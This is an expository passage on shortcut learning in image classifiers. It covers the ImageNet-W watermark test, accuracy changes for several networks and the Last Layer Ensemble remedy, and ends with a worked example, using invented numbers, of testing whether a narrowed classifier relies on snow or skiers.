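Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, while none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. To test for reliance on it, they made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture. Since the object stays the same and only the cue changes, this is close to a direct measurement of reliance, though the watermark covers some of the object. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop over all the networks they tested was 10.7 points. Some of the results were:

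| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark, all classes | Change with watermark, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 points | +52 points |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 points | +22 points |
| SWAG, new head only | 85.7% | −4.9 points | +8 points |
| SWAG, full fine-tuning | 88.5% | −3.1 points | +18 points |

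Training on altered textures aims to reduce reliance on texture. Judged by the carton pictures, it increased reliance on the watermark, which raised accuracy by 52 points instead of 40. But the class has only 50 validation pictures, so the difference is six pictures. Over all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7, which suggests less reliance on it. That drop is smaller even as a share of the network's lower starting accuracy. These figures alone don't settle whether training against texture increased reliance on the watermark. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and doesn't target any particular cue, did better on both measures.

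SWAG is a large vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion pictures. One version was fully fine-tuned on ImageNet and the other got only a new head, so both learned the labels from pictures in which watermarks tend to appear with cartons. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 18 points in the fully fine-tuned version and by 8 in the other. Full fine-tuning can change more of the network, so it can also teach the network a shortcut that the target data supports. But the difference between the versions is only five pictures, and the fully fine-tuned version lost less accuracy over all classes.

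Li and colleagues conclude from their wider tests on UrbanCars and ImageNet that methods designed to suppress one shortcut often amplify others. Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, alters the training pictures in a different way for each known shortcut. For example, it changes textures to counter the texture shortcut and adds random watermarks to counter the watermark shortcut. It also keeps the unaltered pictures and uses an ensemble of last layers instead of a single head. They report that it reduces several shortcuts together without strengthening any of them.

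The developer has to know which kinds of cue to expect, but doesn't have to label the cues in each picture. Li and colleagues argue that no method can remove unknown shortcuts without assuming something about what they look like.

### A check for a narrowed classifier

Suppose a developer has reduced a network from 1,000 labels to 15 and wants to know whether it still relies on snow to recognise skis. With 200 test photographs of people skiing on snow, the developer can combine the controls described earlier with a test for a second cue:

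1. Take the old network's scores for the 15 remaining classes only, and use the highest as its prediction.
2. Make two edited versions of each photograph, one with grass in place of the snow and one with different snow.
3. Run the old and new networks on every version. Count the pictures whose label changes, and record how far the lead of "ski" over the next-highest class falls.
4. Repeat this for a second cue by painting out the skiers and leaving the skis. For comparison, paint out an equally large patch of scenery.
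5. Edit both cues in the same picture.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Labels changed, old network with 1,000 classes | Old network with 15 classes | New network with 15 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different snow | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Grass instead of snow | 70 | 30 | 12 |
| Patch of scenery painted out | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Skiers painted out | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Grass, and skiers painted out | 110 | 52 | 60 |

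Retraining reduced reliance on snow. The effect of snow fell from 30 changed labels to 12, or from 26 to 8 after subtracting the changes that the editing itself causes. The drop from 70 in the first column to 12 in the last overstates the effect of retraining, because 40 of those 58 labels stop changing as soon as the developer ignores the other 985 outputs, before any training.

The effect of the skiers, calculated in the same way, rose from 6 labels to 30. When both cues are removed, the new network changes its label on 60 pictures, compared with 52 for the old one. The new network relies less on snow but more on the skiers, so testing for snow alone would have made the fine-tuning look successful.

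The developer can choose the second cue by listing the features that contribute most to the new head's score for "ski" and looking at the pictures that activate them, as Singla and Feizi did. Retraining with several random seeds would show how much the counts vary by chance. A control copy retrained on all 1,000 labels would show whether the shorter label set caused the change.

If reliance had fallen for both cues, the developer could repeat the edits with sand or bare rock in place of grass, and with skis that are small or half buried. After full fine-tuning, the developer could also train one linear classifier to detect snow from the old features and another from the new ones. If the classifier trained on the new features did no better than chance, the final features would no longer contain information about snow that a linear head could use, though earlier layers still might.
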